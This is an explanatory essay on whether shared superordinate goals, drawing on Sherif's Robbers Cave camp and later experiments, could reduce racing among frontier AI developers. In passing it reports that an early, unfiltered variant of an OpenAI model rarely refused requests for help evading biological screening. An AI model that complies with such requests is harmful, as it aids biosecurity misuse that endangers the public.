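# Can superordinate goals reduce racing between rival frontier AI developers?

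## What racing and superordinate goals are

On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, four companies that build the most capable AI systems, backed a slower pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went first with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other three endorsed his argument within nine hours. Their companies went on competing. In November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new flagship model, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

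Appeals like Amodei's, to a danger that all the companies face, may fit social psychology's concept of a superordinate goal. Such a goal matters greatly to two or more rival groups, and none of them can reach it alone. In the 1950s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif found that superordinate goals could get two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp to cooperate. Can a shared goal also change how rival AI companies compete?

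### Who the rivals are and what they want

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, which can do many kinds of task. This boundary shifts with every release, so lawmakers have looked for a fixed one. California's law, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it to address opponents' concerns. A company could cross the computing threshold and still trail the best models by a year, so the looser definition, based on capability, is more useful for studying a race.

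In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon very close to Astra, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026), a Chinese review of OpenAI's year. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, compete with them.

Developers compete most visibly for customers, and one weak release can cost a developer a lot of business. OpenAI ended November with an annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its own expectations, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. (An annualised figure projects the income of a shorter period over a full year, and companies calculate it in different ways.) Early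 testers had disliked GPT-6.2, which seems to explain at least part of the stall. Meanwhile, business customers had moved towards Anthropic, and Google's new model was gaining users.

Investors also compare the developers. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI lowered the target for its own funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still could not fill it, though it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. According to 凤凰网, an investor with stakes in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing.

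Developers also compete for staff and computing power. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points to the ever-growing pay packages that developers offer. Goldman Sachs expects the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that developers must earn a profit on that investment, so they have to outpace one another and stop customers from leaving for cheaper models that anyone can download.

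The last prize is being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the people who run these companies appear to sincerely believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will more or less decide the fate of humanity. President Trump expressed a similar view in September: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Whether the belief is right matters less for the race than the fact that people with large budgets hold it. This prize is also harder to share than the others, because a bank can buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic but only one developer can reach AGI first.

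### Racing dynamics

Companies can compete without racing. Racing, in the sense that matters for safety, is competition in which each developer moves faster or takes less care than it would if its rivals also held back. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, uses a broader description, in which developers or states rush to release AI systems for strategic or economic advantage, making unsafe releases more likely. The narrower definition excludes a company that simply does not care about safety, because it would be reckless even without rivals. A racing company would rather be careful but thinks it would lose too much to its rivals if it were.

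*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how racing unfolds. One company cuts back on safety work and ships sooner, and the others do the same to protect their positions. All of them end up spending less on safety than they would like, and their relative positions hardly change. Amodei uses the same reasoning in reverse to argue for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. If everyone slows together, he argues, developers gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

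Competition can also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that fierce competition will produce a good deal of spending to prevent many types of accident, since customers dislike products that fail and preventing accidents tends to make the product better. Competition does less to prevent rare catastrophes, because research on them brings returns late and wins few customers now. Amodei is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a "race to the top", in which a company with responsible practices attracts recruits and its rivals then copy the practices. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence, and he concedes in the same essay that being ahead "also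 accelerates the field".

The clearest documented case of a safety step shrinking under competitive pressure is OpenAI's testing of its o3 model in spring 2025. GPT-4 had six months of safety testing. For o3, testers had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and sometimes under a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Both articles drew on a Financial Times investigation that cited eight people familiar with the matter, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes. Those people said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless".

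This is reasonable evidence of racing, but not proof. The sources are anonymous, and the motive they describe is their interpretation. Better tools could have made testing shorter without making it worse, though the complaint about resources suggests that efficiency wasn't the only reason. The definition also requires that OpenAI would have taken longer if its rivals had waited. The company's Charter slightly supports this, since it has long warned against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Most evidence on racing will also fall short of proof, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done under less competitive pressure.

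A more recent release gives some idea of what testing before release can catch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside check for biological misuse that began on 26 October and ended with a final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. A developer that skipped this testing would have had one less chance to notice the early variant's weakness. Eighteen days of outside work on one kind of risk is not directly comparable to six months of general testing, so we can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI now tests for longer than it did in 2025.

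### Superordinate goals

The term "superordinate goals" comes from Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958). He meant goals that are "compelling and highly appealing to members of two or more groups in conflict" but that no group can reach with its own resources and energies. A water shortage at Sherif's camp created such a goal, because each group badly wanted water and needed the other's help to get it.

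People often use the phrase "superordinate goal" for things that fail one test or the other. Most often, they confuse it with a shared value. Every frontier developer says it wants AI to be safe, but rivals can share that value without needing each other. A developer can make its own models safer by itself, and it can even use safety to beat its competitors, which is what the "race to the top" relies on. But it cannot alone stop every other company's model from causing a catastrophe. Amodei's plan includes both steps a company can take alone and steps that need other companies. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers with ongoing, employee-like access, without needing anyone else's agreement. Limits on the speed of AI progress, however, protect the public only if the other companies accept them too.

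One participant in the expert study suggested another possible superordinate goal. Developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. This is closer to Sherif's meaning than a general wish for safety. If the backlash would hit the whole industry, a careful company cannot protect itself just by being careful, so it has a stake in how its careless rival behaves.

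A common enemy is also different from a superordinate goal. A drought is a problem for everyone, but an alliance against an enemy holds only if the enemy group stays outside it. Sherif found in a 1949 experiment that two groups will cooperate against a third. He left this method out of the 1954 experiment because uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run".

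In AI, a superordinate goal is easily confused with a common enemy. Preventing a loss of control over AI systems is a goal for every developer, including Chinese ones. Staying ahead of China unites American developers by excluding Chinese ones, and it gives the Americans a reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this when he writes that democracies can pace their AI development only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals allows. A common enemy could therefore make American companies friendlier to one another and also speed up their work.

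Finally, rivals may cooperate because a third party makes them. Sherif listed legal sanctions among the existing remedies for group conflict, separately from his own. A company that obeys a rule to avoid a fine need not care about the rule's purpose or trust its competitors. This distinction is central to a dispute about Amodei's plan. He likens its embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's leaders, replies in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties back it up.

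Real arrangements often combine a shared goal with an enforcer. Amodei wants government support for the parts of his plan that are legally difficult for competitors to agree on alone. The participant who raised Three Mile Island suggested that developers could found a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and police each other through it. In such cases, companies may accept an enforcer because they share a goal, then keep their word because of the enforcer. A useful check is to ask what the companies would do without the enforcer.

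### Less hostility is one thing, less racing another

People discussing this subject often claim both that shared goals reduce hostility between groups and that they reduce racing. Sherif's evidence bears on the first claim. He recorded whether boys chose friends from the other group, how they rated its members, and how often they insulted them, and all of these improved after the groups had worked together. The boys also cooperated on the joint tasks. But he reports no second tournament, so his study doesn't show whether the groups would then have competed less hard for a prize that only one could win.

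Racing and hostility can each occur without the other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates racing without hostility. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development, where the Unsafe option offered speed and a way to catch up. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind leaned more towards Unsafe. A simple evolutionary model reproduced this pattern with a few strategies that respond to the rival's behaviour, without assuming any dislike. The paper attributes unsafe choices to the way competition changes the value of taking a risk. Making the players like each other more would not change the advantage of the Unsafe option. The game is idealised and its players were not running companies, so it shows that a race can arise this way, but not how much of the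 AI race does.

Rivals have also agreed to restraint without becoming friends. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's analogy to the Cold War treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their numbers of missiles while each kept its deterrent.

In September 2026, chief executives who had feuded for years praised one another's proposals. That suggests they had become less hostile, or at least more polite. Evidence of less racing would be longer tests, later releases, or a company holding back a model while a rival shipped. The early signs were mixed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race while calling for it to slow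 down.

Lower hostility might still slow a race indirectly, because rivals who trust each other more may believe one another's promises to hold back. But that helps only if each developer would prefer to hold back once it was sure the others would too, and a developer that expects to win may not.

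## The Robbers Cave experiment of 1954

Sherif's evidence that shared goals can reduce hostility between groups comes mostly from three weeks at a scout camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes those weeks almost day by day, so readers can check how well the events support the conclusions. Robbers Cave was the third such camp Sherif ran, and the only one that produced the reconciliation that made the study famous. At the first, in 1949, the two groups never fully made peace, and he cut the second short in 1953.

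### Two groups of strangers

Sherif planned to form two groups, set them against each other and then look for something that would reconcile them. He wanted to rule out the boys' backgrounds or troubles at home as the cause of the fighting, so his team looked for boys who were as alike as possible. Researchers carrying credentials from "higher educational authorities" visited about two dozen public schools in Oklahoma City, according to The Pickup's *Let's Remember the Time OU Psychologists Turned Robbers Cave State Park Into 'Lord of the Flies'*. They watched fifth-graders at recess and read their school records. The 22 boys they chose were about eleven years old, white, Protestant and middle-class. All did well at school and lived with both parents, and none knew each other. The team charged a nominal fee of $25 at most, which allowed it to ask parents not to visit.

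Eleven boys arrived on 19 June 1954 and eleven more the next day. For about a week, staff kept the two groups apart and gave each group jobs that no boy could do alone, such as hauling a canoe overland or making supper from a large lump of raw hamburger. By the end of the week, each group had a leader, a name, and places it called its own. The Rattlers prided themselves on being tough and swore a lot. Two homesick Eagles left, so there were nine Eagles and eleven Rattlers.

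The observers posed as camp counsellors. Each spent at least twelve hours a day with his group and wrote his notes out of sight. The staff also hid a tape recorder at a few key spots.

The groups showed some rivalry before anyone offered them a prize. When the Rattlers heard other boys on the baseball field they considered theirs, their first reaction was to "run them off". Both groups begged for a match. Sherif and colleagues attributed this eagerness to the boys' wider culture. They also warned that quarrels between eleven-year-olds at a camp are not the "grim and lasting problems" of adults.

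### The tournament

The contests lasted four days and included baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent-pitching, skits, cabin inspections and a treasure hunt. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife, while the losers would get nothing. Staff kept the scores close by adjusting the points in the events they judged.

For the first two days, the winners of each match gave three cheers for the losers. But after losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. Staff then timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find the burned remains. The Rattlers blackened their faces and raided the Eagles' cabin that night, and the Eagles wrecked the Rattlers' cabin the next morning, carrying sticks and bats. By the end, counsellors were dragging boys out of fist fights, and both groups objected to eating in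 the same hall.

The rivalry affected the boys' sense of time. In the second tug-of-war, both teams sat down, dug in their heels and held on for 48 minutes, and the Eagles came close to winning. The next day, observers asked each boy how long the contest had lasted. Every Eagle guessed 45 minutes or less, and every Rattler guessed an hour or more.

The Eagles won the tournament on its last event, the treasure hunt, because the staff had arranged the routes in their favor. Sherif and colleagues explain that the final stage needed two intact groups, and the Eagles, already two boys short, might have fallen apart if they had lost.

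### Seven meetings without a shared task

Sherif first tried a remedy popular at the time, letting hostile groups meet as equals while doing something pleasant. Seven times in two days, staff brought the boys together and left them to themselves for between fifteen minutes and an hour. The boys watched short films in the same room, ate in the same hall and set off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. They sat with their own group nearly every time. Whenever the Rattlers went through a door first, the Eagles called out "Ladies first". The seventh meeting, a lunch, ended with the boys throwing bread rolls and mashed potato at each other for eight to ten minutes.

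The evidence against simple contact is weaker than it looks. The trial lasted only two days and began right after the raids, when hostility was highest. The team measured the boys' attitudes at the start of these meetings and at the end of the camp, but not in between, so the evidence that contact failed comes only from observers' descriptions.

### The water, the film and the truck

On the morning of the food fight, staff shut the valve on the camp's water tank, covered the valve with two boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's faucet. At four in the afternoon they told the boys that the water had failed and that finding the fault would take about 25 people. Four search parties, two from each group, checked the line and were thirsty when they met at the tank. For over 45 minutes, boys from both groups took turns digging at the sacking with their knives, until a counsellor finished the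 job with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had no canteens with them. Boys who had traded insults at lunch went off to catch lizards together.

At supper that evening the boys threw food again. The next day, when the Rattlers heard about a possible camping trip, their leader, Mills, asked, "Are those damn Eagles going?"

The second shared goal was renting a film. Both groups wanted to see *Treasure Island*, and staff said that renting it would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. After some haggling, the boys agreed that each group would contribute $3.50. Since there were fewer Eagles, each Eagle owed 39 cents and each Rattler 31. The boys seem not to have minded, because they were thinking about fairness between the groups. During the film, they sat mostly with their own group.

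Two days later staff took both groups to Cedar Lake, 60 miles away. When the boys were hungry, the truck that was supposed to fetch their lunch would not start. The rope from the tug-of-war lay in plain sight, and Mills suggested "a tug-of-war against the truck". The boys threaded the rope through the bumper so that they could pull on both ends. On the first pull, nearly all the Eagles took one end and nearly all the Rattlers the other. On the second pull the groups mixed, and the truck started.

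The groups then made lunch together almost by accident. The Eagles had just voted against sharing the cooking, but the food included an eight-pound can of uncut meat. While they were still arguing about it, one of the Eagles began slicing the meat, and soon everyone was helping. The boys also found that each group's tent was missing parts that the other group had, and they swapped them with few words. When the truck stalled again before supper, they hardly needed to discuss what to do. The next day, when one truck seemed unfit for a trip to Arkansas, they all rode in the other.

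On the last day, most of the boys asked to go home on the same bus. At a stop on the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize from an earlier contest on malted milks for all 20 boys, though they knew the money would have paid for everything they wanted for themselves.

The figures match the observers' accounts. Each boy named the campers he liked and disliked, and rated the members of both groups on words the campers had used about one another, such as "brave", "sneaky" and "stinkers".

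| | Rattlers, after the tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after the tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends chosen from the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Dislikes aimed at the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |

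These changes are large for a single week, but incomplete. Most boys still chose most of their friends from their own side, and the Eagles still directed nearly half of their dislikes at Rattlers. (The Eagles' raw counts, 15 Rattlers among 56 friendship choices, come to almost 27%, so one of the published numbers must be wrong.) The Eagles warmed less than the Rattlers. They had won the tournament, and their leader, Mason, had been its fiercest competitor.

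### The remedies Sherif set aside

Sherif had considered several other remedies before the camp opened. He rejected giving each group favourable information about the other, because groups in conflict tend to ignore or reinterpret facts that have no bearing on their goals. He also rejected prizes for individual achievement, which might have ended the feud, but only by dissolving the groups, and real conflicts are between groups that stay together.

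A third possibility was to have the leaders settle the conflict between themselves. Sherif argued that negotiating leaders still depend on their followers' attitudes, and that people will stop following a leader whose agreements are too far out of step with those attitudes. His team also expected real groups to resent an outsider who came in to lead them.

Sherif had already tried a common enemy in 1949. According to *Journey to Robbers Cave* by Bazar, assistant director of the National Museum of Psychology, his team had the two hostile groups at that camp join forces against an outside softball team. Sherif's only objection to this method was that it widens the conflict, but Bazar adds that the peace between the two groups was temporary. If she is right, a common enemy is a poor remedy even for the groups it unites, which would matter for American AI developers who unite against China.

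Sherif thought that information, contact and leadership began to work once the groups had a shared goal. At the tank and the truck, the boys talked because they had something to plan. A leader whose group already wants the shared goal can take bolder steps without looking like a traitor.

### What he predicted for other groups

Sherif meant his conclusions to apply well beyond summer camps. By 1969 he was telling readers of the *Washington Post* that world leaders "should heed the lesson". Three of his predictions apply to any pair of rivals, including AI companies.

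The first prediction is that bringing rivals together will not help unless they have a task that requires both of them. On this view, a summit dinner for chief executives would do little to reduce their rivalry and might give them another chance to insult each other. The prediction fits what happened at the camp, although two days of contact was a short trial.

Sherif also predicted that one shared task would not be enough. The camp supports this better than his other claims, because the boys went from drinking together to throwing food at each other within hours. Hostility faded only after at least six shared problems in five days, most of which the boys solved. Sherif and colleagues concluded that the effect builds up as habits that work in one task spread to others. The boys first agreed to take turns going in to meals, for example, and later took turns choosing songs. A single joint statement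 from rival companies, however sincere, would therefore be a weak test of the theory and is unlikely to do much to reduce racing.

The last prediction is that leaders cannot go far ahead of their members. The evidence for this is thinner, and most of it instead shows members abandoning leaders who fell short in the contest or were slower to become friendly with the other group. The Eagles' first leader, Craig, lost his position during the tournament after walking away from a losing tug-of-war, and Mason replaced him. When the other Eagles began to mix with the Rattlers, Mason wanted to keep the groups apart, and the boys followed him less and less. Mills, who kept his position throughout, said nothing about sharing a bus home until he could see that most boys wanted to. No leader at the camp tried to make peace while his group still wanted to fight. The closest case was an Eagle called Myers,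 who suggested before the first match that "maybe we could make friends with those guys", but he started the name-calling the next day. For AI companies, the prediction would mean that a chief executive who promises to slow down needs staff and investors who want that too. This is plausible, but the camp did not test it.

### The camp that failed

Sherif's own previous attempt poses the most serious challenge to his account. In 1953 he brought 24 boys to a camp at Middle Grove in New York state, split them into the Panthers and the Pythons, and offered a set of knives to the winners of a tournament. Perry (2016), in *Dirty mirror or focal lens*, used observers' notes and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Staff cheated in favour of one group and then the other to keep the boys angry. While the boys were at supper, Sherif cut the rope of the Panthers' flag so that the Panthers would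 blame the Pythons. But the Pythons each swore on a Bible that they had not done it, and the Panthers believed them. When the Panthers won the tournament, they shook hands with the losers and suggested that the Pythons get a prize too.

The boys were angry, mostly with the adults. They had noticed the rigged scores and said so. Two members of the team, Herbert Kelman and Jim Carper, were uneasy about how far the staff were going, and Sherif stopped including them in staff meetings. Kelman later compared what his colleagues were doing to "getting into the maze with the rat and pushing it". Soon afterwards Sherif ended the experiment.

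Perry's thesis is partly literary journalism. She imagines some scenes, and the former campers she interviewed were recalling events from about sixty years earlier. But the main facts do not depend on her account. Sherif and colleagues admit in their book that they stopped the 1953 study because the boys blamed the camp's administration for the friction. Bazar adds that Sherif later gave the vaguer explanation of "unfavorable conditions".

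The 1953 boys were like those at Robbers Cave and competed for a similar prize that only one side could win, yet the two groups did not become lasting enemies. So competition for a prize does not always produce hostility, at least when the rivals can see someone else rigging the contest. In a way, the boys had found their own common enemy. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) recalls the psychologist Michael Billig's 1976 point that Sherif's experiments had three groups, not two, because the staff were also a group.

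### How much the staff shaped 1954

After that failure, Sherif left much of the planning of the next camp to his graduate student O. J. Harvey. Harvey told Perry that he picked athletic boys because he thought they would be more competitive and identify more with their teams. The 1954 sample of normal eleven-year-olds was therefore skewed toward boys the researchers expected to fight.

Adults also affected events in smaller ways. Sherif and colleagues write that an Eagle found the matches that burned the Rattlers' flag, while Perry writes that staff supplied them. Two of the former Rattlers told her that their group took its name in honour of a staff member who shot two snakes in front of them. In the official account, Mills proposed the name. After so long, it is hard to know which version is right, but the boys clearly looked to the adults more than the design allowed for. Bazar notes that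 nobody told the boys they had been part of an experiment until Perry contacted them over half a century later.

Sherif's team had an answer to at least part of this. They wrote that they had set the scene but left the discussion, planning and work to the boys. They also checked their observers' impressions against the friendship choices and ratings, although the observers themselves collected the choices by talking to the boys in their own group. Other psychologists praised the experiment. Donald Campbell, quoted on Powell's page for the book, wrote that no later experiment in the field had come close to it in scale or completeness. In 1986 Roger Brown called it "the most successful field experiment ever conducted on intergroup conflict", according to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*. Both men wrote before Perry opened the archive, so their praise does not address her criticisms.

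A better defence is that Perry's criticism is most damaging to the tournament stage. If the staff had to push the boys into hating each other, that weakens Sherif's theory of how conflict starts. But AI companies are already rivals, so the useful part of the study for them is what happened after the boys became hostile. The staff's influence matters there too, since the adults who had wanted a fight in the second week wanted peace in the third, and the boys may have noticed. Still, the staff's wish for peace does not explain why the boys went back to throwing food after the first shared task, or why the Eagles voted against joint cooking.

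The study observed only one pair of groups, which is a sample of one for any claim about how groups behave. Sherif's team calculated statistical significance from the boys' individual choices and ratings, such as the Rattlers' 99 friendship choices. But those 99 choices came from eleven boys who had lived together for three weeks and influenced one another, so they were not independent. There was also no comparison camp where the boys had a quiet week after the tournament, so some of the improvement may be due to time.

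### The replications

Two later studies repeated parts of the design. Lutfy Diab ran a camp in Beirut for 18 boys. He divided them into two groups, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the groups and not between the religions, according to Tycholiz's summary in *Realistic conflict theory (RCT)*. This supports Sherif's view that a contest between groups can matter more than the members' backgrounds. But the violence ended the camp before anyone had reconciled the groups, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of shared goals.

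Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer studied English scouts at their annual camp and published the results in 1983. The scouts competed in patrols, much as Sherif's boys had competed in teams, but they already knew one another well, and the competition stayed friendly. This suggests strangers turn into enemies more easily than acquaintances do. That fits the 1953 camp, where the boys had made friends before Sherif split them up, but not the 1949 camp, where the boys had also made friends beforehand and became hostile anyway.

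The studies show that competition often, but not always, makes groups hostile. Neither replication tested whether shared tasks can end hostility, so the only camp evidence that they can comes from Robbers Cave.

### Two things the camp never varied

The tournament ended before Sherif introduced the shared goals. When he cut off the water, the Eagles had already won the trophy and the prize knives, so nothing either group did at the water tank could change the result. Sherif never tried cutting off the water on the morning of the final event, a treasure hunt, when the scores were level. The boys might have cooperated just as well then, or each group might have worried that helping at the tank would tire it out for the hunt.

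When the groups put up their tents at Cedar Lake, the Rattlers were delighted to finish first, because the Eagles had won the tent-pitching contest in the tournament. This competition did no visible harm to the new friendliness, which is a small hint that cooperation can survive some rivalry, but no prize depended on who finished first. AI companies would have to work on a shared danger while still competing for the same customers and investors.

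The boys could also see who was helping. Up to 19 of them stood in a tight bunch around the blocked faucet. At the truck, a boy who let the rope go slack would have been standing next to boys from both groups. When they paid for the film, a boy from each group read out a list of who had contributed. They could see less of each other during the search for the fault in the water line, because the parties walked separate stretches, but a counsellor went with each party and they all met at the tank within about an hour.

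Sherif therefore never learned what happens when a group can slack off in secret. If the Rattlers had been pulling on a rope out of sight, the Eagles would have had to take their word for it, a week after the two groups had wrecked each other's cabins. Most safety work at an AI company is also out of rivals' sight. They can read what the company publishes, but they cannot easily check how many people work on safety, how much computing power those people get, or whether the company overruled them.

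## Later experiments on joint work between rival groups

The boys at Robbers Cave worked together, succeeded at most of what they tried, had finished competing, and remained two separate groups throughout, so nobody could tell from one camp which of these factors mattered. Psychologists, and later economists, tested some of the factors separately by comparing many groups and assigning people to conditions at random. They studied students in laboratories, footballers and cricketers, and factory workers.

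### When the joint effort fails

Stephen Worchel, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, noticed that Sherif had arranged for the shared tasks at his camp to succeed, so the boys might have warmed to each other because they cooperated or because they got what they wanted. Worchel (1973), in *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, separated the two possibilities in an experiment with Virginia Andreoli and Robert Folger on 494 students at the University of North Carolina. A journal published the experiment in 1977.

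Eight to twelve students came to each session for what they believed was a simulation of industrial work. They drew coloured slips that put them in a Red or a Blue group. In separate rooms, the groups planned treatment for a troubled boy and made as many words as possible from the letters of "industriously". In some sessions the groups competed, and only the members of the better group would win 50 cents for each task. In others the experimenter promised to combine the two groups' work, so that both would win or neither would. In the rest, neither group's work affected the other's chances.

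Then the experimenter merged the Reds and Blues and gave them two more tasks, writing a toothpaste slogan and dividing some trucks among their drivers. Everyone would earn 50 cents if an answer met the standard and nothing if it fell short. A teletype machine in the room appeared to grade the answers, but a random schedule decided whether each session succeeded at both tasks or failed at both.

The students rated each member of the other group from 1 (like very much) to 31 (dislike very much), once before the merger and once after the joint tasks. Lower numbers therefore mean warmer feelings. (Worchel printed the final ratings and the size of the change, and the earlier ratings follow from those.)

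| What the groups had done before | Before joint success | After joint success | Before joint failure | After joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competed | 16.5 | 10.3 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| Cooperated | 12.2 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| Worked independently | 12.8 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 10.4 |

After two successes, former competitors liked each other about as much as students who had never competed, but after two failures they liked each other less than when they started. Worchel also asked the students to name the three people in the room they would most like as friends. Former competitors named an average of 1.25 people from the other group after success and 0.22 after failure.

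Failure hurt relations only between groups that had competed earlier. Students who had cooperated or worked independently felt friendlier toward the other group after failing a joint task than before it. Worchel suggests that competitors already think of the other side as lazy or stupid, so they readily blame it when something goes wrong. He didn't measure blame, and he calls this explanation speculation. The result is better supported than the explanation, because a schedule determined which groups were told they had failed, and those groups wrote slogans no worse than the others'.

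Worchel also guessed that hostile groups could cope with a failure, and perhaps even grow closer, if they had already had some successes, but he left that for others to test. If he was right, rivals should start with joint projects that will probably succeed, and an early failure could leave them worse off than no project at all.

The Reds and Blues did not know who had won their contest when they wrote the slogan together, because the experimenter had told them the results would come at the end of the session. The boys at Robbers Cave already knew the results of theirs. Joint success can therefore improve relations while a prize is still undecided, which is relevant to companies that are still competing. But the students could no longer do anything to win the prize, and it was worth a dollar at most.

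### Seeing one larger group

Joint work might change how people feel by changing where they draw the line between "us" and "them". Worchel, Axsom and colleagues (1978) tested a version of this idea with pairs of groups that first competed or depended on each other, and then worked together on two tasks. Some pairs wore matching laboratory coats and others wore different colours. The groups in different colours showed more bias against each other while cooperating than the groups in matching coats did.

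Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the idea into a theory, the common ingroup identity model. People tend to favour members of their own group, even when the groups are trivial and nobody is competing. If joint work leads the members of two groups to think of themselves as one larger group, each side starts to favour people it used to regard as outsiders. Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990) proposed in *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?* that cooperation reduces bias for this reason. In this model, a shared goal matters mainly because it changes whom people see as members of their own group.

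Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) had published the best-known experiment behind the model a year earlier, in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*. They ran 360 University of Delaware students in sixty sessions of six. Each session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. Each group chose a name, imagined that its plane had crashed in the woods of northern Minnesota in January, and ranked ten salvaged items, including a gun, a newspaper and a can of shortening, by how much they would help the survivors.

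The six students then met under one of three arrangements. In the first, members of the two groups sat in alternate seats around one table, picked a new name for all six and agreed on a single ranking. In the second, the groups sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their old names and explained their rankings to each other. In the third, every student sat at a separate table, took a nickname and worked alone.

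About 72% of the students in the first arrangement said the six had felt like one group, compared with 19% in the second. Afterwards each student rated the others from 1 to 7 for honesty, cooperativeness, value to the discussion and likeability.

| | Original group-mates | Members of the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Two groups of three | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
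| Six individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Merging the groups closed most of the gap in ratings, mainly by raising the ratings of former outsiders. Splitting everyone up also narrowed the gap, but mainly because students came to think less of their old group-mates. Sherif had expected individual prizes to have much the same effect, which is why he rejected them.

The students also said whom they would elect to lead the survivors. If people ignored the original groups and did not vote for themselves, 40% of votes would go to an original group-mate, since two of the other five people came from the same group. Original group-mates received 37% of votes in the merged sessions and 53% in the two-group sessions.

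The arrangements in this experiment differed in too many ways at once. Students in the merged sessions could enter a lottery for $10 if their joint answer beat that of another group of six, supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus, and they heard that they had won before they rated one another. So they had a common opponent and a success as well as a new name. Students in the two-group sessions competed against each other for the same lottery and did not know the result when they rated one another. Gaertner and colleagues admit that the differences in goals could explain some of what they found, but argue that the pleasure of winning should have raised the ratings of everyone, including the original group-mates, and it did not.

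A simpler experiment that Gaertner and Dovidio had published in 1986 supports the model better. Two groups cooperated on the survival problem until they agreed, with members of the two groups either in alternate seats or each group sitting together. In alternate seats, the students felt more like one group and showed less bias in choosing a leader. Only the seating differed, so the difference in bias came from how the students saw the group.

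But these were groups of three strangers who had known each other for a few minutes, and a group identity that new is easy to give up. An engineer who has spent five years at one AI company and owns shares in it has much more to give up.

### Keeping two groups, with different jobs

Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown, two British psychologists, proposed a rival account in the 1980s. They argued that people value their groups and resist attempts to dissolve them, so cooperation should keep the groups distinct. Each group should have its own part in the joint work, which it can take pride in and the other group can recognise as useful. They also expected this arrangement to improve attitudes towards the other group as a whole, because someone who comes to like one of its members while forgetting her membership learns nothing about the group in general.

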